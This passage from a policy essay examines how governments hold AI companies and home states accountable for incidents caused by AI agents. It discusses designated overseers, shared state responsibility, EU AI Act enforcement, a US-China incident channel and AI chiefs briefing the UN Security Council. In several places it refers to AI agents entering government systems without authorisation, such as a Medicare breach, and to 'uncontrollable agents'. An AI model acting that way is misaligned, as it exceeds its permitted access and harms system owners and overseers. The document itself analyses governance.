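Money does not show who should have spoken up. Thompson suggests appointing particular people to watch for dangerous faults in how an organisation works, and to fix them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately not assigning individual blame, which he thinks made its report less useful to later decision-makers.

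Applied to AI, this could mean one executive who must report every loss of control within a day, and one official who must then decide whether to warn a foreign government. With both in place and doing their jobs, Services Australia would have known about the breach in August. Overseers would do much to fill the gap in knowledge and end the waiting, at very little cost, though they would not help anybody collect damages. Thompson admits that they are hard to choose, because they must be independent of the organisation yet know it well, and the people who know a laboratory best tend to be friends and former colleagues of its staff.

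### Sharing responsibility among states

International lawyers have worked on a related problem, in which several states contribute to the same harm and each blames the others. In 2020 André Nollkaemper and colleagues published the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a non-binding scholarly proposal. Under the *Principles*, two or more states or international organisations may each owe full reparation if their wrongful acts together cause an injury that can't be divided between them. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the others.

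This would help if an American company trained a model in Abu Dhabi and neither the United States nor the United Arab Emirates had supervised it. A victim would not need to work out which government's failure had done more of the damage, and neither government could safely wait for the other to act. But the victim would still have to prove that each state had breached its own duty of due diligence, and would need a court that both governments accepted. The *Principles* also apply only to states and international organisations. If OpenAI and the US government were both at fault for the same breach, they would share responsibility in the ordinary sense, but the *Principles* would not make OpenAI liable.

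## Whom other governments hold to account

A government whose systems an AI agent has entered must complain to somebody before lawyers can settle who is liable, and its choice is evidence of who bears special responsibilities. Bukovansky and her colleagues hold that such responsibilities exist only where other members of international society accept them, and governments can show acceptance through their actions as well as through treaties. If governments regularly took AI incidents to the companies, and expected of them what they would expect of a great power, the companies would have begun to bear these responsibilities. If they went to Washington or Beijing instead, as China did over Starlink, they would be treating the home state as responsible.

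A telephone call alone, however, is weak evidence of whom a government holds to account. Australia dealt with OpenAI partly because OpenAI had the logs. Governments also negotiate with parties they refuse to recognise. American and Chinese ambassadors met more than 130 times in Geneva and Warsaw between 1955 and 1970, although the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing as the lawful government of China. Better evidence is what a government asks for, whether it would ask the same of any other business, and what it offers in return.

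### Regulating the companies directly

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies, not on their home states. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 54 requires companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so European officials can deal with an American company without going through Washington. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

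These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91) and, if those are not enough, examine the model, including its source code (Article 92). It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also fine a company, including for giving misleading answers, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

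The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or recall under these powers. That is unsurprising after four months, especially since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also doesn't have to publish its requests for information, so outsiders may not hear of an inquiry until it ends.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The authority had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. When the authority asked what data it collected, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing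 Italians' data, but the order could not make the company explain what it had already done with that data.

Home states sometimes enter these disputes, though usually to defend their companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people, and later that month the State Department barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law.

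Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, not to victims. A new product liability directive will let individuals claim for death, injury and some property damage caused by defective software, including AI, without proving fault. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Governments and companies can't claim as victims under the directive. In the earlier example of a Portuguese hospital group, the patients' families might have a claim, but the hospitals would need another law to recover their €50 million.

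### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council used nearly the same words the next day. Neither announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions companies. Neither government promised to restrain its developers, inspect them or answer for what they do.

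The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

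A channel for warnings would still affect companies, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which would cover a Chinese version of the Medicare breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, Beijing might never be told about an agent that only read some files.

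American officials have described aims that bear more directly on what the companies do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also suggested the two sides could discuss protocols for responding to uncontrollable agents. Exchanging practices doesn't oblige either government to impose them on companies. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

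The first session took place during trade talks in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments agreed to hold the next session before the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Caixin still described the next session as due five days later, so the leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as that session. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the session's date as 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether the two sides met that day.

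The Shenzhen meeting produced little about companies. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That limits what armed forces may do. Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what these would be or how they would apply. The guardrails could eventually include requirements for developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

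Even so, the agreement is good evidence that the two governments regard themselves as responsible for managing a crisis. Standing beside Trump in September, Xi said that their countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). This is close to the traditional argument for great-power duties, except that private laboratories hold most of the American capability. But three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

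If the channel works, an American official would have to warn Beijing about a serious incident. Australia, an American ally, has no such arrangement and might still depend on the company to notify it.

### Executives at the Security Council

On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems*). Under Rule 39 of its procedure, the Council can invite anyone it considers competent to provide information. Briefers, who often include charity workers and academics, have no vote and no right to return. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, briefed the Council at its first meeting on AI, in 2023.

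Altman told members that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should shape them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Both men asked states to take on more responsibility. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Delangue wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but also warned about power becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries.

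Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the Council not to accept AI companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because their own choices produced the race (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

In the replies that Hürriyet Daily News reported, members disagreed about international rules but all gave the main task to governments. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Barrot called for an international framework. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and urged governments to build their own expertise. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. None proposed giving the companies a share in managing international security.

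Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each new technology it releases is safe, which goes further than the company's written policy. A state's promise of that kind can be legally binding. In 1974, in cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements had committed it to end atmospheric nuclear tests. A company's statement to the Security Council has no such effect in international law, so a government that relied on Amodei's promise would depend on Anthropic choosing to keep it.

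The Council has much stronger powers over states. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It could require similar laws on dangerous AI if no permanent member vetoed the resolution, but the United States probably would, given Kratsios's remarks. Even if the resolution passed, the legal duty would fall on states, which would have to impose rules on their companies.

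Private organisations can have a larger role in interstate bodies. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, and they vote separately. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. The employers' delegate represents the country's businesses in general, not a single firm. No one has offered OpenAI even this limited kind of role at the United Nations.

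### Ambassadors to the technology industry

Governments began sending diplomats to technology companies well before they had complaints about AI agents. Denmark announced the first such post in 2017 and based its ambassador, Casper Klynge, in Silicon Valley. Denmark's foreign minister at the time, Anders Samuelsen, compared the largest technology companies to a new kind of nation.

Denmark's technology ambassador has a more limited role than the title implies. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers relations between states, so Denmark can't formally accredit an ambassador to Google, and Google can't send one to Copenhagen with diplomatic immunity. A technology ambassador can explain Danish concerns, hear about products early and learn whom to call in an emergency. OpenAI might also have found such a contact useful when it had to warn Australia.

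Klynge left in 2020 to work for Microsoft. Such moves are common and not improper, but a government that relies on personal contacts can lose those contacts to the company it was trying to influence.

### What an affected state can get

| Channel | Information | Change of conduct | Compensation | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct approach to the company | What the company chooses to share | A promise that it can later withdraw | Only if the company agrees | Yes, if the company is willing |
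| EU regulation | Yes, with fines for misleading answers | Yes, for models on the European market | Not from the regulator | No |
| The US-China channel | A warning, if the other government knows of the incident | Only by persuasion | None provided | Possible, from the other government |
| A Security Council briefing | What the speaker volunteers | No, unless the Council then binds states | No | Only if the speaker offers one |
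| A technology ambassador | Informal and sometimes early | Only by persuasion | No | Only by persuasion |

A powerful enough country can get compensation directly from a foreign company. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, President Obama summoned the leaders of BP, a British company, to the White House. BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, and its chairman apologised to the American people. Britain's government was not a party to the arrangement. BP had strong reasons to agree because it had valuable business in the United States and faced American courts and prosecutors.

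EU regulation is the most dependable way to get answers, but only a large market can easily make a foreign company accept such rules. The incident channel helps two countries. Most other governments can only ask the company for help or ask the United States to intervene, and there is no established procedure for requesting US intervention.

### Recognition or business as usual

These dealings can be read as a sign that governments are starting to recognise AI companies as having special responsibilities. Prime Minister Albanese took his complaint to Altman himself, and the Security Council asked Altman and Amodei about a danger to international peace. The EU places heavier duties on developers whose models have unusual capabilities, which matches part of the definition of a special responsibility. Governments also seem to expect more of these companies than the law requires, as Albanese did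 when he complained about the late warning.

The other reading is that states are regulating foreign businesses as they always have. Obama's meeting with BP did not make BP a quasi-state. States have also put heavier duties on the largest firms before. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial officials, has published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, and regulators make those banks hold extra capital. This isn't usually taken to mean that the banks help manage international order. Australia's complaint about the delay also doesn't require OpenAI to have a special rank, since any company should warn the owners of systems its agents have entered.

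The second reading fits the evidence better so far. States have given the companies work and have sometimes listened to them, but have not given them rights to match. The governments that replied to Altman and Amodei kept the task of managing AI for themselves. Still, expectations are growing faster than the law, as the first reading holds. A third possibility is that governments go to the companies because the American government has offered them no better place to go, in which case their appeals would mostly be evidence of a gap in what that government provides.

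Future incidents could help to tell these readings apart.

- **Which party a government approaches when it has a choice.** Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese network after the incident channel is working. If Beijing uses the channel, it is treating the United States as responsible. If it regularly goes to the company first, and for more than technical help, the case for recognition becomes stronger.
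- **Whether governments ask for help with harm the company did not cause.** Any business might have to repair its own damage. A government that insisted OpenAI had a duty to defend hospitals against another developer's agent would be asking for something much closer to a great power's service.
- **What companies receive in return.** A permanent seat or a vote for particular companies in an international body would be strong evidence of recognition. Another invitation to brief the Security Council would not be.
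- **How governments react when Washington does answer.** If the United States set up an office for foreign complaints about its AI companies and other governments moved their complaints there, the present calls to companies would look like a substitute for a missing home state.

Australia's planned law will provide some evidence too. A duty to report incidents would be ordinary regulation. It would be more unusual for Australia to ask a few companies to help run the country's defences against AI agents and to consult them before changing the rules. So far, the government has announced only ordinary regulation.
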